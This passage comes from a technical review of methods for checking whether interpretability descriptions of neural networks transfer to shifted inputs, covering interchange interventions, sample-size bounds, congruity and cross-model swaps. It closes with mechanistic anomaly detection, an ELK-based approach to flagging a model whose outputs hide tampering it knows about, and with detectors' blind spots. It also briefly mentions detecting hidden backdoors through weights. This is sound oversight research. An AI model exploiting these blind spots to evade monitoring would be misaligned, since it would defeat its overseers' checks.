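| Nainani and colleagues | Both names repeated | Circuit | 0.90 of the model's logit difference | 1.29 and 2.59 times the model's |
| Feucht and colleagues | From sums to months, weekdays and hours | Layer and position | IIA about 100% within each task | At least 40% from sums to other tasks |
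| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | From 2 or 3 groups to 20 | Algorithm | Position explains the answers | Position explains about 20% in the middle |
| Friedman and colleagues | New bracket patterns | Simplified attention | Nearly all predictions agree | Many predictions differ |

Linear maps did not transfer more reliably than non-linear ones. In two comparisons, one with each kind of map, the map transferred in the trained network and failed in the untrained one. A rotation, which is linear, still worked after every change in Alpaca but fell to 0% in the untrained LLaMA. A non-linear map still worked on new names in a trained Pythia model but failed in an untrained one. The failures in trained networks had other causes: an algorithm that left something out, a circuit with missing connections, or a simplification that discarded too much. Two comparisons are too few to conclude that alignments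 in trained networks usually transfer.

We can't tell from these cases whether symbolic tasks help, because a short program could solve every task in the table. We would need the same kind of test on a less exact task, such as judging the tone of a letter. The experiments on code give a small hint that symbolic tasks may hurt instead. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is larger where the model must apply a precise rule, and smaller where many local clues point to the same answer.

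The mildness of the shift seems a more promising explanation, but only if "mild" doesn't refer to the wording. The addition mechanism carried over when a sum was replaced with a question about months, which changes nearly every word, while the IOI algorithm stopped working when only "Mary was happy" was added. In the successful cases, the shift replaced the content (the prices, names, answer words or units) and left the steps of the algorithm as they were. Several of the failures came from making the problem larger, with another repeated name, a longer list or deeper nesting. These inputs require decisions that the trusted inputs never did, such as which of two repeated names to drop.

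This pattern is a hypothesis formed after seeing the results, and some of them don't fit it well. The simplified bracket models went wrong on new patterns even when the nesting was no deeper than before. An added adverb disrupted the agreement circuit, although it doesn't change which noun the verb agrees with. The researchers also chose which shifts to test, often ones the model could handle, so we can't use the share of successes to estimate how often descriptions transfer in general.

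A proper test of the hypothesis would take one network and one frozen alignment, and change the content and the size of the problem separately. None of these studies did that. Apart from those by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the main experiments also used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they provide little evidence about the largest models in use.

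## How should one check a description on new inputs?

To check a description on new inputs, researchers should make every choice using the trusted inputs, keep those choices fixed, and then swap activations within and between the trusted and new sets. If the score drops, searching for the variable again can help show whether it has moved or the algorithm has changed. Each step guards against a particular mistake, and several studies use parts of this procedure.

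### Fixing the description in advance

We should choose the high-level model, the site, the size of the subspace and the alignment map using only the trusted inputs. A search usually covers many layers and positions, so if we pick whichever site scores best on the shifted inputs, part of its score will be luck.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and then judge, with "Yes" or "No", whether each program was correct. They used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controls this verdict, then tested it on programs in another programming language, such as C++ instead of Python. They chose the layer using only programs in the original language.

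They also compared the learned subspace with random ones of the same size, using a simple classifier on each to estimate which verdicts were right. For the model Qwen3-Coder, the classifier on the learned subspace ranked a right verdict above a wrong one 70% to 75% of the time in the new languages, compared with 48% to 61% for random subspaces. This suggests the advantage came from the learned directions and not just from using fewer numbers.

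It helps to fix a pass mark as well. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* studied sentences in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief or the past. The study trained a subspace on one of these contexts, applied it unchanged to the others, and computed

> transfer index = (score on new context − random score) / (score on original context − random score)

If the subspace scores 1.0 on its original context and 0.8 on a new one, and a random subspace scores 0.3, the index is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1.0 − 0.3), or about 0.71. In the study, an index of 0.7 or more counted as a shared mechanism, a threshold set in advance. Three models averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The third model's three training runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, so a single run could have landed above or below the threshold.

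### Filtering both sets of inputs

The usual filter, which keeps only inputs the model answers correctly, should apply to both sets, and to sources as well as bases, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the description. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models continue repeated sequences. For instance, after A B C D and some other tokens, A B C should lead to D. In the smallest model, swaps gave the predicted answer only 47% of the time, but this roughly matched the model's ordinary accuracy on the same examples, so the score is no evidence against the description.

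Filtering out inputs that the model gets wrong can remove far more of one set than of the other. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on IOI, for example, it would discard 2% of the ordinary prompts but 29% of those rewritten as short stories. The result would then apply only to the stories that the model gets right. Researchers should therefore report how many inputs remain in each set.

Two easy precautions come from *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026). The first is to copy a prompt's own activations back into its run. If this changes the output, something is wrong with the procedure itself. The second is to match each source and base in template, items and answer format, so that they differ mainly in the computation they call for. In swaps between trusted and shifted inputs, the source and base can still match on everything except what the shift changes.

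### Swapping in four blocks

The source and the base can each be trusted or shifted, which gives four blocks of swaps:

- Trusted source, trusted base: this repeats the original test on fresh pairs and gives a score to compare the others with.
- Shifted source, shifted base: this tests whether the description works among the new inputs.
- Shifted source, trusted base: this tests whether the new inputs produce the variable in a form that the familiar computation can use.
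- Trusted source, shifted base: this tests whether the computation on new inputs can use the variable in its familiar form.

Each block needs separate scores for informative pairs and for pairs whose output should stay the same. Suppose four small networks all answer (o1 AND o2) OR o3 correctly on both trusted and shifted inputs. On trusted inputs, each stores o1 AND o2 in the neuron h. The table shows how they differ on shifted inputs. Each cell gives the percentage of successful swaps on informative pairs, then on the remaining pairs, assuming the bits are fair and independent.

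| What the network does on shifted inputs | Trusted to trusted | Shifted to shifted | Trusted to shifted | Shifted to trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Adds 10 to the value in h, and subtracts it later | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 35 | 50 / 65 |
| Uses another neuron, and leaves h at 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 96 |
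| Computes the OR-first formula, with o1 OR o3 in h | 100 / 100 | 33 / 77 | 67 / 54 | 67 / 77 |

If swaps succeed within the original inputs and within the shifted inputs but fail between the two sets, the network probably uses the same algorithm but encodes the variable differently. If swaps into shifted base inputs never change the output, the site no longer affects the output on those inputs, so the variable may have moved to another site. If swaps among shifted inputs succeed on some informative pairs but also change the output on pairs where it should stay the same, the site still affects the output but holds something other than the proposed variable.

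A pooled score would hide these differences, since the idle site in the third network would score 81.25% among shifted inputs. In the second network, the altered run always gives the same answer, which happens to be right for half of the informative pairs, so the 50% scores there don't indicate partial success.

Real networks will give less tidy patterns, and several changes can occur together, so the table is a guide to which explanation to test next.

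Some studies copy states in only one direction between trusted and new inputs. Campos and colleagues, in one of their methods, copied each new program's state into the runs on 16 fixed trusted programs. This needs few swaps per input, but it can't show whether the network still uses the subspace when it processes the new program. Testing that requires using the new program as the base, the input whose run receives the copied state.

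A swap can also appear to succeed without carrying the variable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) copied activations from texts that name emotions into texts that convey emotions without naming them. Copying from a text about rage into one about grief succeeded every time in all three models tested, but success meant that the model still read the grief text as grief, whatever the source's emotion. *Whether, Not Which* concludes that the swap carried a general signal that the text was emotional. A high-level model in which the site holds the particular emotion would predict "rage" after the swap, so these swaps would count as failures under that model.

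#### A comparison of common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped inputs into bands by how common their tokens were in the models' training data, then swapped activations within and between bands. Each swap replaced the whole activation vector at the last position with the one from a source input, and it succeeded if the model then gave the source's answer. In the four larger models, at least 94% of swaps between bands succeeded. In every model, the success rates within and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

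When the same-band swaps were repeated at every layer, none in the first three layers made the model give the source's answer, so the result depends on where the swap takes place. The swaps worked best late in the network, such as at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the vector may already contain the answer. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models encode answers the same way for common and rare tokens, but weak evidence that they compute those answers the same way.

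The circuits give better evidence of a shared computation. The researchers found a circuit separately for each band and tested it on the other bands. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from.

They then checked that this method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table, depending on a single token at the start of the prompt. In six models, disabling different components confirmed that copying and recall used different routes. Connections found only for one gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −6%. This control supports the conclusion from the circuits but doesn't test the swaps.

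### Refitting after a failure

If the frozen alignment fails on shifted inputs, we should search for the variable again on those inputs. The new search should use the same kind of alignment map, the same subspace size and the same number of training pairs as the original, and we should score it on held-out shifted pairs.

If the refit restores the score, the algorithm still fits, and the variable may have moved to another site or direction. In the third network in the table, the search would find the neuron that now holds o1 AND o2. We could then copy the value of h from a trusted run into that neuron in a shifted run. If the output changes as predicted, the two neurons also encode the variable in the same way.

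This last check is harder when the variable occupies several dimensions, because the two searches may return different coordinates for it. We would need to learn a translation between them on some pairs and test it on others, but a flexible translation could create a match that wasn't there.

A refit can also succeed because the original alignment was imprecise, even if the network's code didn't move. In the earlier two-neuron example, every direction between about 14° and 23° scored 100%, but only part of that range might work on the shifted inputs. To check this, we can train one alignment on the original and shifted inputs together and run all four blocks again. If a single alignment of the original kind passes all four, the network uses one code for both sets, and the first search located it only roughly.

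If the refit fails, the algorithm may have changed. When the small network switches to the OR-first formula, no new alignment at that layer can pass every swap, because o1 AND o2 can't be recovered from the values stored there. But a search can also fail because of, for example, too little data or poor settings. To check, one can run the same search on an equally large sample of trusted inputs. If it succeeds there but repeatedly fails on the shifted inputs, a change of algorithm becomes more likely. Testing a rival algorithm is better still, because a rival that passes explains the failure.

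Finding different components when refitting a description on new inputs is weak evidence that the model computes differently on them. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, circuits from different frequency bands shared 36.6% of their combined connections, while two circuits from the same band shared 38.5%. Circuits from different bands therefore differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches on the same band, and researchers who ran each search once could easily have mistaken the difference for two mechanisms.

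#### Why a flexible refit proves little

If a rotation fails, success with a more powerful alignment map wouldn't show that the old variable is still there, because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit. For example, a network that has switched to the OR-first formula could appear to use the AND-first formula if the map supplied the missing distinctions.

When we refit the map on the shifted inputs, we should keep the original restriction on it. If there is a good reason to relax the restriction, we should run the same controls against false passes as in the original search, including a search for a nonsensical variable on the shifted inputs. We should also try the more flexible map on the trusted inputs, because a score from a rotation on one set isn't comparable with a score from a non-linear map on the other.

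### How many swaps are enough?

One comparison in *Whether, Not Which* used only eight pairs. Even if all eight had succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 63%, at 95% confidence. Asiaee proposes statistical methods for avoiding conclusions that rest on too few tests.

We first state the distributions of inputs and interventions used to compute the score, including how we choose the sources and how many variables we swap at once. Each of the four blocks uses a different combination of input and intervention distributions, so the four scores estimate different quantities.

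If we decide on the number of swaps in advance and draw them independently, a standard inequality gives the number we need:

> n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the true value lies outside it. For ±2 percentage points at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is 4,612. Halving the margin takes four times as many swaps. Informative pairs need their own sample of this size, and drawing them separately is usually easier than waiting for enough to turn up.

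The four blocks have two scores each, so any of eight intervals could also miss the true value. A simple correction is to divide δ by eight, which raises the requirement to about 7,200 swaps per score, or nearly 58,000 in all.

These swaps must be independent. A thousand inputs can form almost a million ordered pairs, but a single unusual input appears in about 2,000 of them. Campos and colleagues had a similar problem because their models wrote up to ten programs per task, and programs for the same task tend to have similar results. They estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, which keeps related programs together. For swaps, we can draw new inputs for every pair or resample whole inputs in the same way.

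#### Looking at the results early

The formula no longer holds if we check the score as the swaps run and stop when it looks good. With enough checks, a chance fluctuation will put the score on the desired side of the threshold. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after every swap, with the stated probability that every interval contains the true value.

Asiaee's simplest version divides the allowed error among all possible stopping points, which widens the interval. After 4,612 swaps, the margin is about 4.8 points instead of 2, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 31,000 swaps.

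A second version narrows the interval when the results vary little. It tests each possible error rate by placing imaginary bets against it. If the rate is correct, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. We exclude any rate for which the stake grows that much. When a network passes nearly every swap, this quickly excludes high error rates.

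Asiaee tried both versions on the digit-recognition network described earlier, which was trained on MNIST, and on its smaller copies. For the copy that kept the 256 most variable neurons, with a 10% chance of swapping each one, the betting method needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement with the full network, and the simple method needed 1,141. For 95% agreement, the betting method needed 252 tests and the simple method 6,888. When the chance of swapping rose to 50%, none of the smaller networks could be shown to reach even 90% agreement.

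The choice of method also affected a comparison between two ways of shrinking the network. One disagreed with the full network 3.3 points less often than the other. With the simple method, the margin of error on this difference was 6.7 points, so the order could have been due to chance. With the betting method, the margin was 1.6 points, smaller than the difference itself.

The other experiment used GPT-2 small and IOI circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads. Asiaee restored these heads' activations in runs on corrupted prompts and measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned. Each circuit recovered 96% to 97% of it on average. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 7 percentage points with the simple method and about 0.5 with the betting method. With the betting method, Asiaee could establish at least 90% recovery after 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for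 the 3-head one.

These intervals apply only to the score. A 3-head circuit and a 13-head circuit can both be certified, and certification doesn't show which one better describes the mechanism. The recovery score also counts anything above 100% as 100%, so it would have hidden the error in the frozen IOI circuit described earlier, which preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did when both names recurred.

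#### Looking for failures

Trying more swaps like the ones that failed can reveal what went wrong, but the average result then no longer describes the original distribution. Asiaee corrects the average by mixing targeted tests with ordinary ones and weighting each result by the probability of choosing that test under the original distribution, divided by its probability under the mixture.

For example, suppose that 1% of sources contain a third name, and that swaps from these sources always fail while all others succeed. The true error is 1%. If we draw 70% of the sample from the original distribution and the other 30% only from sources with three names, three-name sources make up 30.7% of the sample, and the raw error is 30.7%. Giving each three-name source a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, brings the estimate back to 1%. No weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, because 70% of the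 sample still comes from the original distribution.

Targeting didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's main comparisons on the digit network. To show that a poor copy agreed less than 70% of the time, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests, while a targeted sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. To show that a good copy agreed at least 90% of the time, ordinary sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and the targeted sampler took 3,800. But the poor copy failed on nearly half of all tests, so there was little need to search for failures. Targeting seems more useful when failures are rare and the aim is to understand them.

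### Finding where a description holds

Even an accurately measured score of 75% doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Li and colleagues find them with a graph in which each point is a correctly answered input. They link two inputs if swaps succeed in both directions for every variable in the high-level model. If the description is exact, every pair of inputs is linked.

They then look for groups of inputs that have at least 98% of their possible links. Requiring every pair to be linked would exclude an input over a single failed swap, and finding the largest such group is impractical in general. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and repeatedly adds whichever input leaves the group densest. It saves the largest group it finds, removes those inputs and repeats the process on the rest. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input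 belongs to.

This takes many swaps. A graph of 512 inputs requires 261,632 for each variable, because every pair needs a swap in both directions.

#### Logic and lists

In the logic task, Li and colleagues used these groups to identify o1 AND o2 as a missing variable. They then applied the method at an earlier site that partly matched o1 AND o2. In one of the resulting groups, o1 was always false, which suggested that the network represents o1 separately before combining it with o2. They recovered the steps of the AND-first formula starting from the output alone.

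In the other main test, Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. According to the description, the model retrieves the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of the possible links were present. The well-described group was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, which fits the weakness in the middle of lists described earlier.

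A classifier that used only the position reproduced this division fairly well. Among the unseen inputs that it assigned to the well-described group, swaps had an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to 98%, with 97% of the possible links present. The activations therefore contain information, beyond position, about where the description fits. A classifier can also raise this accuracy by accepting fewer inputs, so researchers should report the size of the group too.

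#### Languages spoken in cities

In the third test, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS and the city facts from RAVEL to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded on held-out pairs. The graph had about 10% of its possible links but contained dense groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of around 98%. A classifier predicted the groups of unseen cities with 90% accuracy.

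Li and colleagues infer that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The 98% is weak support for this, because swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a subspace with no effect would pass too. Such a subspace would also fail on swaps between languages, and would produce dense groups of cities that share a language. To show that a group is well described, we need pairs inside it for which the swap should change the answer. The list experiment has such pairs, because its well-described group includes questions about different positions.

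### Combining partial descriptions

If a description fits only some inputs, another one may fit the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* tested this on GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the early layers, the three numbers could be swapped separately, and by layer 11 only the total could. In the layers between, no single description of the unfinished sum fitted every input. "The first two numbers have been added" fitted some inputs, and "the third number is still separate" fitted others.

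For each candidate description, the method builds a graph of all 1,000 inputs that records whether swaps between each pair succeed in both directions, one or neither. It ranks the inputs by their number of successful swaps and adds them to a group in that order until the average success rate would fall below a chosen limit. The description with the largest group is assigned those inputs, and the method repeats the process on the remaining ones. Inputs that no description fits well enough are assigned to the trivial model.

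Combining descriptions also clearly helped in a second task, where the model evaluated logical expressions such as NOT (NOT x AND y). One combination of two descriptions covered 88% of the 64 possible inputs with every swap succeeding, while neither description alone covered half.

The combined description is more accurate, but it assigns inputs by their swap results instead of by a general rule, so it makes no predictions about inputs outside the set it was built on. A classifier like the one Li and colleagues use could supply the rule.

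Li and colleagues tested their classifiers only on unseen inputs from the same distribution. A shifted input may belong to none of the groups, but an ordinary classifier will still assign it to one. If the classifier puts a sentence with a third name in the well-described group, this shows only that the sentence resembles the trusted inputs in the features the classifier uses. We still have to run swaps on a sample of the shifted inputs it puts in that group.

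One can also build a new graph from trusted and shifted inputs together, keeping the alignment frozen. If the shifted inputs join the existing groups, and those groups contain informative pairs from both sets, the description probably extends to the shifted inputs. If the shifted inputs are densely linked to each other but have few links to the trusted inputs, the network may be storing the value differently for them, for example with 10 added.

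## Can two computations be compared when the algorithm is unknown?

The swap tests described so far need a high-level model to predict the output, and nobody has one for most of what a large language model does. The algorithm for indirect object identification has three steps, but nobody can write down the steps for continuing an arbitrary paragraph. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore estimate whether two networks use the same algorithm without finding out what that algorithm is.

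### Comparing sets of networks

One algorithm can describe many networks, and several algorithms can fit one network, so we learn little about whether two computations match by comparing a single pair of networks. Sun and Toneva instead compare sets of networks. They call a high-level model at a chosen level of detail an "interpretation" and all the networks it describes its "implementations". Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

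This definition also has an approximate version. For each implementation of either interpretation, we measure the distance to the nearest implementation of the other. The distance between the two interpretations is the largest of these distances.

The level of detail and the permitted alignment maps have to stay fixed. Otherwise, any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent, provided each has an unused variable. A single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so an unused variable in one network could encode everything the other network computes.

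### Congruity

Nobody can list all the implementations of an unknown algorithm, but we can make some of them by altering a network where it doesn't matter. If a component has no effect on the task, a network with a different value there should still run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva turn this into a procedure:

1. In each network, find the components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
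2. Alter some of them to make variants of the network. For indirect object identification, this means giving unused attention heads the outputs they would have had on a sentence with the names exchanged.
3. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first network's variants are closer to each other than to the second network's variant.
4. Do the same with the roles reversed, and repeat with new variants.

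The distance between two variants is based on two linear maps, one fitted from the first variant's activations to the second's and the other fitted in the opposite direction. The distance is the larger of the two maps' errors.

Let p₁ be the share of rounds in which the first network's variants are closer to each other, and p₂ the same share for the second network. The score, called congruity, is

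> congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If both networks have the same set of implementations and we sample it the same way, a network's own variants are no closer than the other network's. Both shares are then about one half, and congruity is 1. The table gives other cases.

| How the variants are arranged | p₁ | p₂ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sets are mixed together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The two sets partly overlap | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
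| The two sets are far apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One set is a tight cluster in the middle of the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the score. It can arise when the second network's variants are the corners of a square and the first network's variants are crowded around its centre. Each corner is closer to the centre than to any other corner, so p₂ is 0, while p₁ is 1. Congruity is then perfect even though the sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would expose the problem.

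### Tests with known differences

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a case where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates without sorting.

Given the shorter list 3, 1, 2, one of the sorting algorithms puts the numbers in descending order (3, 2, 1), adds 0, 1 and 2 in turn, and checks that the results are all equal (3, 3, 3). One of the others replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list (2, 0, 1) and checks for repeats.

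They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then used a form of interchange intervention training to make 100 more networks that implement the same algorithm. These networks had 2 to 6 layers and varied greatly in width, so a shared architecture alone couldn't explain a high score. Each of the 600 networks was right at least 96% of the time.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. If the four-by-four block of comparisons behind the 0.43 includes each algorithm's comparison with itself, at close to 1, different sorting algorithms average only about 0.24.

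This is good evidence that congruity can separate algorithms, but the conditions were favourable. Training had pushed all 100 networks for each algorithm towards the same intermediate variables. Networks that learn the same algorithm without such training may have less similar activations. The experiment also didn't test the shortcut of altering unused components, because the implementations were separately trained networks.

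The second experiment did use that shortcut. It compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect object identification, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to the 2.8-billion-weight version, which is much harder to analyze. But models in one family share their training data and most of their design, and this alone could make their activations similar. Two of the smaller Pythia models also had raised scores with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. The variants of one model share all their weights, so we would expect them to be closer to each other than to any other model's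 variants. High scores between models of different sizes are therefore a little surprising, and the averages don't rule out the lopsided pattern in the last row of the table.

### One model on two kinds of input

The third experiment is the most relevant to shifted inputs because it compares GPT-2 with itself on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 had to name parts of speech from examples, such as answering "adjective" after "tree:noun; run:verb; quick:adverb; fluffy:". In the second, it predicted next tokens in 100 sentences from the web. Sun and Toneva divided these tokens into kinds and asked which kinds GPT-2 predicts in a way that resembles its part-of-speech computation.

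They had no algorithm for either task. For the part-of-speech task, they copied the outputs of attention heads from prompts with correct labels into prompts with shuffled labels, and identified the ten heads that mattered most.

| Next tokens | Congruity with part-of-speech identification |
|---|---|
| All tokens (control) | 0.48 |
| Articles and prepositions | No detectable difference from the control |
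| Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Higher, medium effect |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher, medium effect |
| Other punctuation and opening brackets | Small effect |

Sun and Toneva had expected this pattern. Where a sentence can correctly end depends on whether it has a subject and a verb, while the choice between "a" and "the" depends more on meaning.

Sun and Toneva point out that a one-layer transformer can predict a closing bracket from little more than an earlier opening bracket. That rule doesn't use parts of speech, so a high score for closing brackets may come from something simpler than a shared algorithm, such as both computations ignoring most of the sentence's meaning.

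The control score is also hard to interpret. The average next token scores 0.48 for similarity to part-of-speech identification, which is higher than the sorting algorithms score for similarity to each other, even on the more generous of the two readings. Only the differences in score between kinds of token are very informative.

The distance measure fits a linear map between two sets of activations on the same inputs, so it doesn't directly apply when the two tasks have different inputs. Somebody has to decide which input in one task corresponds to which in the other, and the theory doesn't cover this case. For trusted and shifted inputs, we could often avoid the problem by building matched pairs, such as an ordinary sentence about Mary and John and a short story about the same two people. We would also need a baseline from two separate samples of trusted inputs.

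Even then, congruity would be closer to a test that refits the alignment than to one that keeps it frozen, because the linear map can account for a variable moving to another neuron.

### What the method has to assume

Congruity requires only a list of components that don't matter, not a complete circuit. Activation patching can find these with fairly little compute, but it usually tests one component at a time. Components that look unimportant individually may matter together, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Altering them all at once could therefore change the mechanism that the variants are supposed to preserve.

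Shifted inputs require a new list. For example, altering a component that detects a third name is harmless on two-name sentences, where the component does nothing, but could change the computation on sentences with three names.

The choice of alterations also determines the level of detail at which the method compares the algorithms. A researcher can tell from a high score that the networks match at some level, but not what they compute there. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone doesn't reveal the algorithm.

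Their theory gives less support than it first appears to. They prove an upper and a lower limit on the distance between two interpretations, based on the distance D between the networks' activations. The lower limit is

> (D − e) / (1 + c)

where c measures how strongly changes inside the network affect the measured activations. The term e adds up how far each network's layers are from being a linear recoding of its output, and how far the two networks' outputs differ. A positive limit would show that the algorithms differ. But a lemma in the same paper proves that D is never greater than e under these assumptions, so the limit is never above zero and can't rule anything out.

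The upper bound depends on how much the implementations of each interpretation vary, so similar activations guarantee similar algorithms only when that variation is small. The support for congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

### Swaps between networks

Similar activations are only indirect evidence, because a network may not use the part that is similar. Copying activations from one network into another is a more direct test. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends distributed alignment search to do this. It learns a separate rotation for each network (with a change of scale allowed), then copies the first k rotated coordinates from a source network into a receiving network. If these coordinates hold everything that matters for behaviour, the receiving network should continue as the source network would have. The test compares the result with the source network's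 behaviour, so it doesn't require a known algorithm. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, and Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

In one experiment, networks read a series of symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state from step to step, and small transformers both did this almost perfectly. Two standard similarity measures, which check whether networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike, gave fairly high scores for their internal states. But swaps between those states mostly failed because the networks count differently, which the similarity measures didn't detect. Earlier work showed that the transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so replacing one state doesn't reset the count.

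We could use the same method on one network by learning one rotation for trusted inputs and another for shifted inputs. Success would show that the two states hold interchangeable information at that point, but not that the network computed it the same way.

Comparing two versions of one model may not require a learned map. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. The models read which object was in each of seven boxes, then named the contents of one box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time and the fine-tuned models 82%. The researchers ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same input and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B.

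Copying in the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the better models' accuracy. Llama-7B and the better models must encode those outputs in much the same way, since no translation was needed. But these heads carry the answer itself, so we can infer little about the earlier steps from this improvement. Copying in the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also improved accuracy substantially. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because Llama-7B still had to use the position to find the object.

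Swapping activations between versions of a model can also provide evidence against a proposed explanation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain Fourier planes, which represent values as angles, raised the original model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions along which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from outside the Fourier planes, the part researchers could readily interpret.

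All these methods depend on the inputs that researchers choose to run. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing weights, for models whose computation can be written in terms of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers). Its measure can therefore reflect a mechanism that no test input triggers, such as a hidden backdoor. It can compare a model before and after someone inserts the backdoor, but it can't compare how one model handles trusted and shifted inputs, because the weights are the same for both.

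## Can the test flag a single unusual input?

Researchers can score a single input by copying the variable's activation from that input into many trusted runs and counting how often the output changes as predicted. In experiments, low scores were good predictors of wrong answers. It is less clear whether the score would also detect a correct answer that the model reached in an abnormal way, which is the harder task in anomaly detection.

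### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's output to reflect the information encoded in it, even when nobody can check that output.

His example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Usually the cameras show a diamond because it is still there. But a thief could replace it with a fake between two frames of video, and a model that predicts the swap would still predict video of what looks like the diamond. The information that the diamond is gone would be somewhere inside the model, but not in its output.

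Christiano's plan starts with trusted cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault. We look for an explanation of how the model's internal workings lead it to predict a diamond in those cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction on a new input. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, but if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, it stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation doesn't account for the prediction after the swap, so we flag the input, even if nobody had thought of fakes beforehand.

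The trusted cases may include a few thefts that nobody noticed. Suppose the model's predictions of a diamond have three internal causes, which account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and we believe that at most 1% of those cases involve tampering. Only the rarest cause could then be tampering, so we flag a new input if that cause alone explains the prediction. This rule fails if normal behaviour has many causes that each account for less than 1% of the trusted cases, because we would flag every input.

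Christiano considers another kind of false alarm more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever new defence that stops a thief could be flagged because it is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. He suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a thief tampers with both, the readings no longer share that cause. Whether a detector could use this difference depends on the definition of an explanation, which ARC was still trying to work out.

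Christiano names causal scrubbing as one possible definition. A verified high-level model and its alignment could play the same role, and swaps could test whether that high-level model still applies to the new input.

### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Out-of-distribution detectors compare an input, or the activations it produces, with trusted data and flag it if it is too far from that data. They can flag inputs that the model processes as usual and miss inputs that it processes differently. Suppose we have verified the IOI algorithm in a model on sentences with American names, and then give the model a sentence about the poets Li Bai and Du Fu. The detector flags the sentence because the names are unfamiliar, even if the model drops the repeated name and outputs the other one as usual.

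Suppose one sentence about Mary and John occurred thousands of times in the training data, and the model completes it from memory. The sentence resembles the trusted ones and "Mary" is the right answer, so a detector that compares inputs doesn't flag it, even though the model didn't run the algorithm.

Comparing activations helps only if the other mechanism produces unusual values. In the earlier network with two contexts, the site s holds o1 AND o2 in context A and o1 OR o3 in context B. Its value is 0 or 1 in both, so a detector trained on the values of s in context A flags nothing in context B.

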